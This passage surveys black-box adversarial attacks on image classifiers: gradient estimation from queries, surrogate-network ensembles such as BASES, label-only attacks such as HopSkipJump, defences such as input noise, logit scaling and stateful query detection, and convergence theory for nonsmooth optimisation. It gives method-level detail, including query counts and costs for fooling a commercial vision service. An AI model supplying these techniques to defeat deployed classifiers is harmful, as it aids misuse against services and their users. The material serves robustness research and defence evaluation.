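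Smoothing the noisy gradient estimates also helps. *ZO-AdaMM*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, combines random directions with a variant of Adam, whose running averages reduce the noise. In theory, the error after a given number of steps is about √d times larger than with true gradients. In one experiment, the method searched for a single change that would fool Inception-v3 on 100 photographs. After 40,000 steps, its change fooled the network on 84% of them and had a squared length of 38.4. The Gaussian sign method's change fooled it on 74% and had a squared length of 67.7.

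They also found that optimisers can get stuck if they rescale each variable and then return to the nearest allowed point. Suppose we minimise −2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ + x₂ may not exceed 1, starting from (0.5, 0.5). A sign step raises both variables equally, and the nearest allowed point is (0.5, 0.5) again, so the search never moves, although (1, 0) would lower the value from −1.5 to −2. Attacks with a separate limit on each pixel value avoid this problem, because clipping each value gives the right allowed point however the variables are scaled.

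In *Learning to Learn by Zeroth-Order Oracle* (2019), Ruan, Xiong and colleagues trained the optimiser itself, using two small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. One turned gradient estimates into steps, and the other set how widely to perturb each pixel. After training on attacks against 100 images, the pair reduced the loss on 100 new images faster than hand-designed optimisers, including Adam. When the search grew from 49 variables to 784, the number of steps needed also grew more slowly with the learned perturbations. Training needs either true gradients or a number of queries proportional to d, so it is worthwhile only if the optimiser is used for many attacks.

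### Borrowing gradients from other networks

Public networks can serve as surrogates, ready-made substitute models whose gradients an attacker can compute without querying the target. Surrogates alone are unreliable for targeted attacks. Only 18% of the targeted images that Liu and colleagues made on public networks in 2016 fooled Clarifai. Combining surrogates with a few queries works much better.

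Juuti and colleagues began with a photograph of the target class, as the partial-score attack does, and moved it towards the original image. They used the gradients of about ten public networks at each step, and normally sent no queries until the image was within 0.05 of the original in every pixel value. They tested against Inception-v3, with only the top score visible. A version that used a random subset of the networks at each step succeeded on 75% of images within 1,000 queries, with a median of 14. The Gaussian method never succeeded within 1,000 queries. With a limit of 100,000, it succeeded on 88% of images, using an average of 44,158.

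The surrogates worked best when they resembled the target. A single attempt fooled ResNet-152, whose surrogates included four smaller networks from its own family, on 58% of images, but fooled Inception-v3 on only 12%. Juuti and colleagues therefore suggested trying surrogates first and using Gaussian estimates for the remaining images. This raised success on Inception-v3 to 94% and cut the average number of queries to 13,477. On ResNet-152 it succeeded on every image with an average of 1,419 queries.

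A May 2019 attack on Google Cloud Vision reused the picture of the two skiers and aimed for the label "Canidae", the dog family. The attack took about 500 queries on average and could change each pixel value by at most 0.1. The estimated price was about $0.60, compared with $26 for the 2017 method.

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, went further by searching over the weights given to the surrogates. Their attack, BASES, combines 20 public networks, each with its own weight, and uses gradient descent to make an image that fools the weighted combination. It first queries the target with the image made using equal weights. If that fails, BASES makes and sends two more images, one with a single network's weight raised and one with it lowered. It keeps the better weights and moves on to the next network. This is one-variable-at-a-time search,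 as in ZOO, but with 20 variables instead of thousands.

With changes limited to 16 of 255 brightness steps, targeted attacks took an average of 3.0 queries on VGG-19 and succeeded on 95.9% of images. On DenseNet-121 and ResNeXt-50, they averaged 1.8 queries and succeeded on more than 99%. TREMBA, an earlier attack that searches 1,568 variables inside a generator trained on surrogates, took 92 queries on VGG-19 and succeeded on 89.2%.

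A few scores are enough because the attacker only uses them to choose among images that are already likely to fool the classifier. Weighting the 20 networks equally fooled VGG-19 on 54% of images at the first query, and up to 50 queries raised this to 96%. Three scores are too few to determine a useful direction among 268,203 pixel values, but they can help to pick a good mixture of the networks. The computation has moved to the attacker's own computer, where making each image took about 18 seconds on a graphics card.

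On Google Cloud Vision, BASES changed the top label on 91 of 100 photographs with 2.9 queries per image. This was easier than getting skiers labelled as dogs, since any other top label counted. The service often gives several overlapping labels, such as "dog" and "dog-like mammal", so some successes may only have changed their order. Guo and colleagues had used a stricter test, requiring all three original top labels to disappear.

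The result is little evidence of how efficient pure estimation can be, because pure estimation has to learn everything about the target by measuring it. The lower bounds for convex functions cover the case where the function could be any member of a wide class. With a classifier trained on ImageNet, an attacker can get much of the gradient from other networks trained on the same images. Without such networks, the attacker has to use estimation or simple search. Cai and colleagues name this as a limitation for tasks other than image classification. Even in image classification, a difference in architecture between the target and the surrogates can hinder the attack. In one test they prepared images using VGG-19 in place of the target and sent them to a vision transformer, whose architecture differed from that of most of the surrogates. The success rate rose with more queries, but only from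 18% to 63%.

### Which counts can be compared

The table lists the main results for attacks that use the classifier's scores. A "per value" limit caps the change to each pixel value, and a distance is the total change ‖x − x₀‖. "Gaussian" is the natural evolution strategies attack. Query counts are averages unless marked otherwise.

| Tested by | Attack | Goal and scores visible | Change to the image | Target | Queries | Success |
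|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | ZOO | targeted, all | kept small, no fixed limit | Inception-v3 | 2,226,405 | 76% |
| Tu and colleagues | AutoZOOM | targeted, all | kept small, no fixed limit | Inception-v3 | 13,525 | 100% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Gaussian | targeted, all | 0.05 per value | Inception-v3 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Gaussian | targeted, top one | 0.05 per value | Inception-v3 | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
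| Zhao and colleagues | ZOO | targeted, all | kept small, no fixed limit | Inception-v3 | 2,110,000 | 78% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gaussian | targeted, all | limit per value | Inception-v3 | 34,128 | 98% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ZO-ADMM | targeted, all | 0.05 per value, distance kept small | Inception-v3 | 16,058 | 97% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gaussian | untargeted, all | limit per value | Inception-v3 | 4,785 | 100% |
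| Zhao and colleagues | Bandit priors | untargeted, all | limit per value | Inception-v3 | 1,259 | 94% |
| Zhao and colleagues | ZO-ADMM | untargeted, all | 0.05 per value, distance kept small | Inception-v3 | 891 | 98% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gaussian | untargeted, all | average distance 8.27 | ResNet-50 | 28,174 | 85.4% |
| Guo and colleagues | Bandit priors | untargeted, all | average distance 5.00 | ResNet-50 | 5,251 | 80.5% |
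| Guo and colleagues | SimBA, pixels | untargeted, all | average distance 3.98 | ResNet-50 | 1,665 | 98.6% |
| Guo and colleagues | Gaussian | targeted, all | average distance 11.39 | ResNet-50 | 20,614 | 98.7% |
| Guo and colleagues | SimBA, pixels | targeted, all | average distance 9.53 | ResNet-50 | 7,899 | 100% |
| Cai and colleagues | TREMBA | targeted, all | 0.063 per value | VGG-19 | 92 | 89.2% |
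| Cai and colleagues | BASES | targeted, all | 0.063 per value | VGG-19 | 3.0 | 95.9% |
| Juuti and colleagues | Surrogate gradients | targeted, some | 0.1 per value | Google Cloud Vision | about 500 | one image |
| Cai and colleagues | BASES | untargeted, some | 0.047 per value | Google Cloud Vision | 2.9 | 91% |

The safest comparisons are between rows with the same testers, goal, visible scores and target. For example, in untargeted attacks with the Gaussian method, Zhao and colleagues measured 4,785 queries and 100% success on Inception-v3, while Guo and colleagues measured 28,174 queries and 85.4% success on ResNet-50. The difference in networks doesn't explain the gap, because Guo and colleagues found Inception-v3 harder to attack with SimBA than ResNet-50. In their tests, the Gaussian method also needed more queries for untargeted attacks than for targeted ones, although untargeted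 attacks are easier. Its default settings were probably a poor fit for untargeted attacks. The targeted rows, where SimBA needed about 2.6 times fewer queries, therefore give a fairer picture of SimBA's advantage.

The figures of 11,550 and 34,128 for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 differ partly because one is a median and the other an average. A few images that need very many queries can raise an average greatly without affecting the median.

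Attacks in the same group may distort an image in different ways. SimBA on pixels changes a few hundred colour values by 0.2 each, or 51 brightness steps, and leaves the rest alone. Its total distance is small, but each change exceeds a limit of 0.05. The Gaussian attack stays within that limit but changes nearly every pixel, so its total distance is larger.

The two rows for Google's service are not comparable, because the goals, limits and dates differ and Google kept changing the service. *Random Logit Scaling* reported that the strongest score-based attacks of 2026 needed only dozens of queries, far fewer than the 891 that is the lowest count in the table for an attack without surrogates.

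## Hidden scores, hidden gradients and watched queries, 2018 to 2026

A company can defend against score-based attacks by withholding scores, processing images in ways that make gradients useless, adding noise to its answers, or watching for customers who send thousands of near-identical images. Researchers have tried all of these defences, and other researchers have attacked each one.

### The distance to the boundary

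An attacker who sees only the label can at best assign a score of 1 to the predicted class and 0 to all the others. The loss for an untargeted attack is then a step function, 1 while the classifier is right and 0 once it is wrong. A perturbation as small as ZOO's almost never changes the label, so the estimated gradient is almost always zero.

An early label-only method, Boundary Attack, did without gradients. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and takes random steps, keeping those that bring the image closer to the original without restoring the right label. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, found an objective that a zeroth-order method can handle. They searched over directions θ instead of images and minimised

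g(θ) = the smallest distance λ at which x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

where x₀ is the original image. This is the distance from the image to the boundary between classes, measured along θ. For a targeted attack, it is the distance to the region of the target class.

Suppose an image has two pixel values, and a classifier changes its label when a and b, the amounts added to those values, satisfy 3a + 4b ≥ 10. The boundary is 3.333 away along the direction (1, 0) and 2 away along (0.6, 0.8), which is the shortest distance. Turning the direction slightly, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.005), reduces the distance to 3.311. Dividing this change in distance by 0.005 gives a slope of about −4.4, which can guide the search towards a shorter distance even though the label is constant near the original image.

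The attacker measures g by bisection. After finding one point on each side of the boundary, the attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the boundary, and repeats. Later measurements start from the previous distance and move 1% at a time until the label changes. In the example, this leaves an interval about 0.033 wide, which nine halvings shrink to less than 0.0001, so one value of g takes about 11 queries. This precision is necessary because the difference being measured is only 0.022, and dividing it by 0.005 multiplies any error by 200. Cheng and colleagues averaged 20 random directions, so each gradient estimate would take more than 200 queries.

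They described g as usually continuous. It can jump where the boundary bulges, because one ray may just touch the bulge while its neighbour misses it and travels much further. Their proof assumes that g is smooth. Bringing the average squared length of its gradient down to δ² then takes on the order of d/δ² steps, provided the bisection error is small enough. Bisection adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of queries. If g is only Lipschitz, the bound rises to order d²/δ³. In either case, the search may settle at a local minimum while a much closer adversarial example lies in a different direction.

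In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, the method reached an average distance of 4.71 from the originals after about 127,000 queries, while Boundary Attack reached 5.98 after 123,000. A white-box attack reached 1.94. In targeted attacks on small colour photographs, Boundary Attack ended slightly closer to the originals. The method also worked on gradient-boosted decision trees, which have no gradient even for a white-box attacker. It needed an average distance of 0.61 and about 5,100 queries to fool a tree model that recognised 98% of handwritten digits.

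### One query for each direction

Bisection uses most of these queries to measure exactly how far the boundary has moved. *Sign-OPT* (2019) replaces this measurement with a single query that gives only the sign of the slope. In the example, the attacker can query the point at the old distance, 3.333, along the new direction (1, 0.005). The label there has changed, so the boundary must be closer than before.

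Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used signs to estimate a gradient at the boundary itself. Their attack first uses bisection to move a misclassified image almost onto the boundary. It then sends B slightly perturbed copies, x + μu, and records φ = +1 for each copy that the classifier gets wrong and −1 for each one it gets right. The estimate is

average of φ(x + μu) · u

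Close to the boundary, about half of the directions lead to each side. The attack adds the directions that lead to the wrong label, subtracts the rest and takes the average, which points across the boundary. It steps that way, bisects back towards the original image and repeats.

Without the scores, this estimate is only a little worse. With b random directions in d dimensions, the cosine of its angle to the true gradient is about 0.8√(b/d), compared with √(b/d) when the slopes along those directions are known exactly. More of the extra queries go to reaching the boundary and staying on it. For a 224 × 224 image, each return to the boundary takes about 26 steps of binary search at the recommended precision.

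The perturbation also has to be small enough for the boundary to look flat. If L bounds the rate at which the gradient g of the score difference changes, the cosine between the average estimate and g is at least

1 − 9L²μ²d² / (8‖g‖²)

The attack therefore makes μ proportional to 1/d. Chen and colleagues proved convergence for a version that uses the true gradient, so the proof doesn't cover estimated gradients.

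Their tests on ResNet-50, with 100 ImageNet photographs, gave these median distances from the original:

| Attack | After 1,000 queries | After 5,000 | After 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Cheng and colleagues, untargeted | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

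A distance of 0.84 corresponds to a change of about half a brightness step in each pixel value, and 10.95 to about seven steps. Targeted attacks need more queries partly because they start from an unrelated photograph of the target class.

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) further speeds up the search over directions. But *Random Logit Scaling* reports that label-only attacks still need thousands of queries, far more than the best score-based ones. Hiding the scores therefore greatly increases the number of queries an attack needs, but doesn't prevent it. It also withholds confidence scores that some honest customers need.

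### Gradients that mislead

Some defences seemed to protect a network even from an attacker who had its weights. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) suspected that many of these defences only made adversarial examples harder to find. They tested several with Spall's simultaneous perturbation, averaging over many random-sign directions at each step.

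One defence compresses each image as a JPEG file, which involves rounding, before classifying it. Rounding is another step function, so backpropagation gives a slope of zero. Differences of function values can still measure the overall trend. For example, a number rounded to the nearest tenth rises by 0.6 between 0.2 and 0.8, so the difference over that distance gives a slope of 1, the same as without rounding.

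Earlier tests had avoided the rounding by attacking the undefended network and sending the resulting images to the defended one. Under such a test, the JPEG defence kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet with changes of up to 2 of 255 brightness steps. Using simultaneous perturbation to attack the compression and the network together reduced this to 0%.

A stronger defence, PixelDefend, uses a long series of small updates to move each image towards one to which a separate model assigns a higher probability. Gradients shrink almost to nothing as they pass back through these updates. Simultaneous perturbation cut its accuracy on small colour photographs from 75% to below 10%, with pixel changes of up to 8 steps. Uesato and colleagues noted that the attack was slow and that a search using more computation might find more adversarial examples.

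Attackers could break some defences with ordinary gradients, without estimating them from function values. A classifier protected by a denoising network that had won a defence competition kept 75% accuracy when the attacker ignored the denoiser, but 0% under an ordinary gradient attack on the two combined. Accuracy with random resizing and padding of images fell from 36% to about 1% when the attacker averaged gradients over the random choices.

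By contrast, an adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy against a gradient attack and 51% against simultaneous perturbation, a gradient-free attack. The gradient attack failed and the gradient-free attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images. This suggested that the network's gradients were informative and its resistance was real, though Uesato and colleagues called the evidence far from conclusive.

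In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. Some gradients were missing or wrong, for example because of rounding. Others were random, or vanished or exploded in very deep computations. They developed techniques for getting around all three problems.

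HopSkipJump produced the same pattern of results using only predicted labels. On handwritten digits, with each pixel value changed by at most 0.3, it fooled a network whose training had masked its gradients on 86% of images within 1,000 queries. It fooled an adversarially trained network on only 11.0% of images after 50,000 queries, compared with 7.4% for a gradient attack.

These results explain why a gradient-free attack is a useful check even for people who have the weights. An attacker with gradients has more information and should normally do at least as well, so if the gradient-free attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a standard suite that includes this check. It runs three white-box attacks and then Square Attack with 5,000 queries,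 and counts the worst result for each image. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and uses it with perturbations of several sizes.

Other researchers run simultaneous perturbation as a separate check. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), the strongest network kept 64.9% accuracy against it and 61.1% against a gradient attack. The search was large, using batches of 8,192 perturbations for 40 steps. But a defence can hinder both kinds of attack at once. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) examined five warning signs that researchers commonly use to identify unusable gradients. They found that the signs miss some cases, so a defence can pass all five checks and still fall to an attack designed specifically for it.

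### Noise in every answer

A defender can also add a little random noise to every image before classifying it. The attacker's two queries then return f(x + μu + νv₁) and f(x + νv₂), where ν is the size of the defender's noise and v₁ and v₂ are separate Gaussian vectors that the attacker never sees. If f is nearly linear with gradient g, the difference divided by μ is

gᵀu + (ν/μ) · gᵀ(v₁ − v₂)

The first term is the slope along u, which the attacker wants. The second has mean zero and variance 2(ν/μ)²‖g‖². Multiplying by u adds 2d(ν/μ)²‖g‖² to the mean squared length of the gradient estimate, which would be (d + 2)‖g‖² without noise. For large d, the noise makes the mean squared length about 1 + 2(ν/μ)² times as large. With ν = 0.02 and μ = 0.001 the factor is 801, so the attacker needs about 800 times as many directions for an equally accurate estimate.

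Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the ratio ν/μ also controls how many queries the whole attack needs. When they tested the values above on ImageNet, the Gaussian attack had failed on 76.2% of images after 10,000 queries.

An attacker can send each image M times and average the answers, which divides the variance of the noise term by M. But this also takes M times as many queries for each direction, and by the formula the total number of queries is proportional to M + 2(ν/μ)², so it is always better to spend the queries on new directions. Consistent with this, the Gaussian attack on ImageNet failed slightly more often with ten repeats and the same limit of 10,000 queries, on 78.1% of images. But repeats reduced Square Attack's failures from 35.3% to 17.1%. Square Attack changed pixel values by 0.1 in this test, so ν/μ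 was only 0.2 and a few repeats were enough to make most of its comparisons reliable.

The formula also implies that noise has little effect when the probe is wide. At ν = μ = 0.01 the factor is only 3, and the Gaussian attack almost never failed on small colour photographs. But curvature causes more error with a wider probe, and on ImageNet, increasing μ from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the Gaussian attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

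The defender can respond with more noise, but that makes the classifier less accurate. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, measured the loss:

| Noise size ν | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | ResNet-20 on small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76.13% | 91.34% |
| 0.001 | 76.10% | 91.33% |
| 0.01 | 75.47% | 90.57% |
| 0.02 | 73.91% | 87.56% |

Noise at ν = 0.01 cut the average success rate of six attacks on ImageNet from 87.9% to 10.0%, with up to 20,000 queries per image. Noise also hinders the three attacks that used only labels, because most of their queries lie near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip the label. On small colour photographs, it flipped the label on about a quarter of the attackers' queries but on only 2% of ordinary images.

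Byun and colleagues also tested HopSkipJump with a majority vote over repeated queries. At 10,000 queries, voting over five repeats lowered its success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%. At 200,000 queries, voting over 20 repeats raised it from 31.0% to 46.6%. Noise therefore gives much less protection against an attacker who can make many queries.

Qin and colleagues argued that earlier work had overestimated how well small noise protects a classifier, because it had not let attackers adjust the perturbation size. When they tuned both this size and the number of repeated queries, the Gaussian attack still succeeded on 75.5% of ImageNet photographs against noise of 0.02, and Square Attack on 89.9%. The noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. Fine-tuning the network on noisy images let the defender raise the noise to 0.05, but accuracy fell further, from 74.90% to 71.15%.

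Noise also does not affect an attacker's surrogate networks. Byun and colleagues found that noise could not stop an attack that combined queries with surrogate gradients. Adding adversarial training reduced that attack's success from 100% to 42.4%, but adversarial training lowers accuracy much more than small noise does.

### Scores changed while the label stays

A defender can avoid the loss of accuracy by changing only the scores. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all of an image's logits by one random positive factor, which never changes the label because the highest logit stays highest. Suppose a two-class classifier produces logits 2 apart. It would normally give the leading class 88%, but it gives 73% if the factor is 0.5 and almost 100% if the factor is 10. Two nearly identical images can therefore get very different scores, and the difference between them is useless for estimating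 the gradient. The defence does not affect label-only attacks, a limitation noted in the paper.

AAA, a defence from 2022, changes the scores without randomness. It reshapes the attacker's loss into a wave, so that in places the loss seems to fall as the image becomes harder to misclassify. *Random Logit Scaling* describes an attack that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck on the wave. This change raised success rates against AAA by more than 35%.

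The most recent comparison, from October 2026, is in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, which also proposes a defence of its own. That defence computes how each score depends on the pixels, then alters the scores so that an attacker's estimated gradient points away from the true one. The comparison allowed 1,000 queries per image. On small colour photographs, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel value, it gave these results:

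| Defence | Accuracy lost (points) | Success of the bandit attack | Success of Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.0% | 99.4% |
| Noise added to the image | 1.0 | 41.5% | 80.5% |
| Noise added to the logits | 0.6 | 47.7% | 64.1% |
| Random logit scaling | 0 | 25.1% | 47.3% |
| AAA | 0.1 | 38.1% | 43.4% |
| Gradient confusion | 0 | 28.1% | 30.7% |

Input noise was weakest against Square Attack, as expected from the ratio ν/μ, and left it with 83.5% success against ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Gradient confusion was not always the best defence. On a vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of photographs against gradient confusion and 26.7% against AAA. But AAA did worse against attacks designed for it, and the reversing attack raised Square Attack's success to 40.5%.

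The direction that gradient confusion exposes was typically about 50 degrees from the true gradient on ImageNet photographs. Such a direction still leads downhill, and a short step along it makes about 64% as much progress as an equal step along the gradient. An accept-if-better search would wrongly accept or reject about 28% of small random changes, since the chance of an error is the angle divided by 180 degrees. These errors slow an attack, and the test with 1,000 queries cannot show how many attacks would succeed with 10,000.

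The defence also distorts the scores more than rival defences do. On ImageNet, the average change was equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from one class to others, about twice the change from AAA. This doesn't affect customers who only want the label, but it may badly mislead those who use the scores to decide which images a person should check.

### Looking for runs of similar queries

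The defences so far treat each query in isolation, but the estimators need many queries at nearby inputs. With μ = 0.001, a Gaussian perturbation typically changes each pixel value by a quarter of a brightness step. Few ordinary customers would send thousands of copies of a photograph that differ by so little.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting the process of making an adversarial example instead of the finished image. The service keeps a record of past queries and flags any new query that is too similar to earlier ones. This can't catch an adversarial example that the attacker made on a surrogate network and sent only once, so the paper combined detection with existing defences against transferred examples.

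*Blacklight* (2020) reduced the computation needed for the comparison by storing a short fingerprint of each image. It often detected an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack needed several thousand to succeed. The tests also included idealised attacks that knew the exact gradient at every step, so they did not need to probe around each point. Blacklight detected 100% of those modelled on Carlini and Wagner's attack and 81% of those modelled on projected gradient descent, which brings the image back within the allowed change after each gradient step.

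A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Honest customers may also send nearly identical images, such as successive frames of a video or several photographs of the same object. A looser definition of similarity catches more attacks but flags more honest customers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a service that receives a million honest queries a day would wrongly flag a thousand of them. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, pointed out that designers usually choose the similarity measure and its threshold by hand. They proved upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of such measures, so better tuning can improve the balance between detection and false alarms only up to a point. Qin and colleagues also warned that storing and searching a long record of past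 queries would take a great deal of storage and computation.

Later tests made detection look less reliable. *AdvQDet* (2024) reports that all existing detectors suffered from a poor trade-off, and researchers have designed several attacks to evade them. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), some of these attacks assume knowledge that a real attacker could get only by making many similar queries, which a detector would probably flag.

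That paper proposes a stricter detector and tests it against one of the attacks. The attack still produced adversarial examples, but only by adding a large amount of noise, which defeats the aim of making changes people don't notice. The paper argues that any other attack that gets past the detector would need similarly heavy noise. The experiment supports this for the attack it tested, but it can't rule out a better one.

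## Guarantees for functions with corners and many valleys, 2013 to 2026

The attacks on image classifiers worked in tests, but the convergence proofs for convex functions don't apply to them. Many classifiers consist largely of piecewise-linear units such as the ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The scores of such a network are Lipschitz functions of the pixels that have many separate valleys and a corner wherever a unit switches on or off. No efficient method can find the lowest point of every function of this kind, so researchers instead try to prove that a method reaches a stationary point, roughly a place where the function no longer slopes. Until 2020, they had no definition of "stationary" that worked at corners and let them bound the length of the search. In October 2026, researchers settled how the number of noisy measurements needed grows with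 the dimension d.

### The benchmark for smooth functions

A point is stationary to accuracy ε if the function's gradient there has length at most ε. Ghadimi and Lan showed in 2013 that a random-direction search finds such a point on a smooth function of d variables using on the order of d/ε⁴ noisy queries, even if the function has many valleys.

The count follows from the progress of a single step. Suppose each step measures one random sample at two points, as in training on random examples. Let L bound the samples' Lipschitz constants, M the rate at which the gradient changes, and Δ the height of the starting value above the lowest possible one. The mean squared length of the two-point estimate is then about dL². While the gradient is longer than ε, a step of size h lowers the function on average by at least

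hε² − ½Mh² · dL²

The best choice is h = ε²/(dL²M), which decreases the function by ε⁴/(2dL²M) per step. The function can't fall by more than Δ, so there can be at most 2dL²MΔ/ε⁴ such steps. Function values alone don't show which point has a small gradient, so the search returns one of its points at random.

When the function values are exact, the estimate shrinks along with the gradient, so longer steps are safe and the count falls to order d/ε². For the small colour image used earlier (d = 3,072), with ε = 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, the count is about 307,000 with exact values and 31 million without them.

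Both arguments need a finite M. At a corner the gradient jumps, so M is infinite, and so is the bound on the number of steps.

### Two targets that fail

At a corner, the usual replacement for the gradient is Clarke's generalised gradient, the set of limits of the gradients at points approaching the corner, together with all weighted averages of those limits. For |x| at zero, the limits are −1 and 1, so the set contains every number from −1 to 1. Because it includes 0, the minimum of |x| counts as a stationary point. At any other x, the set contains only the ordinary slope.

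No algorithm can guarantee to reach the obvious target, a point whose set contains a vector no longer than ε, in any finite number of steps, even if it sees gradients as well as values. Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved this in *Complexity of Finding Stationary Points of Nonsmooth Nonconvex Functions* (2020). Suppose a function of one variable zigzags, with slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at the tips. However close a search gets to a tip, the slope stays at 1 or −1 until it lands exactly on the tip. For any finite list of queries, two functions can give the same answers but have their stationary points in different places, so an algorithm can't have a better than even chance on both.

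Getting close to a stationary point, such as the tip of a corner, would be enough for most purposes, and in one variable it is easy. *Oracle Complexity in Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2021) showed that it is hard in many variables. It constructs a function that looks like a simple funnel almost everywhere. Near the funnel's apparent bottom, a narrow channel leads in a hidden direction to a flat region, the only place where the function has small gradients. In high dimensions the channel takes up a vanishing share of the space, and queries outside it give no information about its direction. After T queries, the chance that any algorithm, randomised or not, has come within a fixed distance of the flat region is at most CT·e^(−cd), where d is the number of variables and C and c are fixed constants. The number of queries needed therefore grows exponentially with d.

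### Averages of nearby gradients

Zhang and colleagues used a weaker condition, based on a construction Goldstein published in 1977. A point is (δ, ε)-stationary in Goldstein's sense if some weighted average of the generalised gradients at points within distance δ of it has length at most ε.

The function |x| has gradient 1 at x = 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the points within distance δ run from −0.05 to 0.15, and their slopes include both −1 and 1, which average to 0 with equal weights. The point therefore counts as stationary, even for ε = 0. At x = 0.2, every slope within distance δ is 1, so that point doesn't count.

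This condition is useful because, from any point that fails it, some step of length δ lowers the function by more than δε. Let g be the shortest of the weighted averages. Every gradient within distance δ has an inner product of at least ‖g‖² with g, since otherwise mixing a little of it into g would give a shorter vector. A step of length δ directly against g therefore decreases the function at a rate of at least ‖g‖ throughout, for a total decrease of at least δ‖g‖. If ‖g‖ is always above ε, there can be at most Δ/(δε) such steps.

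Goldstein's method can't be run exactly in practice, because finding g would require the gradients at every point in the ball. Zhang and colleagues approximated the method by sampling about 1/ε² gradients at random points for each move. Their version needs on the order of 1/(δε³) gradients in total, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the dimension.

On a smooth function whose gradient is M-Lipschitz, the new condition is almost as strong as requiring a short gradient at the point itself. Gradients within distance ε/(3M) of a point differ from the gradient there by at most ε/3, so they can't average to nearly zero unless they are all short. Zhang and colleagues proved that an (ε/(3M), ε/3)-stationary point always has a gradient of length at most ε.

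Goldstein stationarity can hold at points that are not minima. The function −|x| has slope 1 to the left of zero and −1 to the right, so zero is stationary although it is the function's highest point. Every gradient-based condition has this weakness, since −x² is also stationary at its top. A weakness more specific to Goldstein's condition appears with two variables. The function eˣ cos y has no ordinary stationary point, because its gradient has length eˣ, which is never zero. But its gradient is (1, 0) at (0, 0) and (−1, 0) at (0, π), so the midpoint (0, π/2) is Goldstein stationary for δ = π/2, although the gradient there has length 1. Rescaling the function gives the same result for any δ > 0. Kornowski and Shamir had this kind of case in mind when they wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the definition is the right one.

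### Descending on the smoothed function

Lin, Zheng and Jordan (2022), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, connected Goldstein's condition to the smoothed function that zeroth-order methods already descend on. They smoothed f by averaging it over a ball of radius δ. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients in the ball, so it belongs to Goldstein's set. Any point where the smoothed function's gradient has length at most ε is therefore (δ, ε)-stationary for f.

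In the example, the smoothed slope at x = 0.05 is 0.5, because three quarters of the interval has slope 1 and one quarter has slope −1. The smoothed slope belongs to the set but is not necessarily its shortest member. A search that stops only when the smoothed slope falls to 0.1 must continue to x = 0.01.

The smoothed function is smooth, so the argument for the benchmark applies with one change. Its gradient can change at a rate of order √d·L/δ, which takes the place of M, and the number of steps becomes of order

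d · (√d/δ) / ε⁴ = d^(3/2) / (δε⁴)

when L and Δ are constants. This was the first guarantee for a zeroth-order method on functions that are neither smooth nor convex. Lin and colleagues thought that such problems were "likely to be intrinsically harder" than smooth ones, for which the count grows only linearly with d.

Chen, Xu and Luo (2023), in *Faster Gradient-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, reduced the power of 1/ε, bringing the number of function evaluations down to d^(3/2)/(δε³), though this still contains the extra factor of √d. Their method occasionally estimates the gradient from a large batch of random directions. Between these large batches, it updates the estimate by adding the difference between small-batch estimates at the new and old points. Both use the same samples and directions, and the points are close together, so most of the noise cancels.

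### Removing the extra factor

The factor of d^(3/2) seemed unavoidable, because methods for smooth functions with noisy gradients need a number of steps proportional to the variance of the gradient estimate times the rate at which the gradient can change. Any estimate made from a fixed number of function values has a variance of at least order d. Kornowski and Shamir had proved in 2021 that any smoothing method with a reasonable query count gives a gradient that can change at a rate of order √d, up to logarithmic factors.

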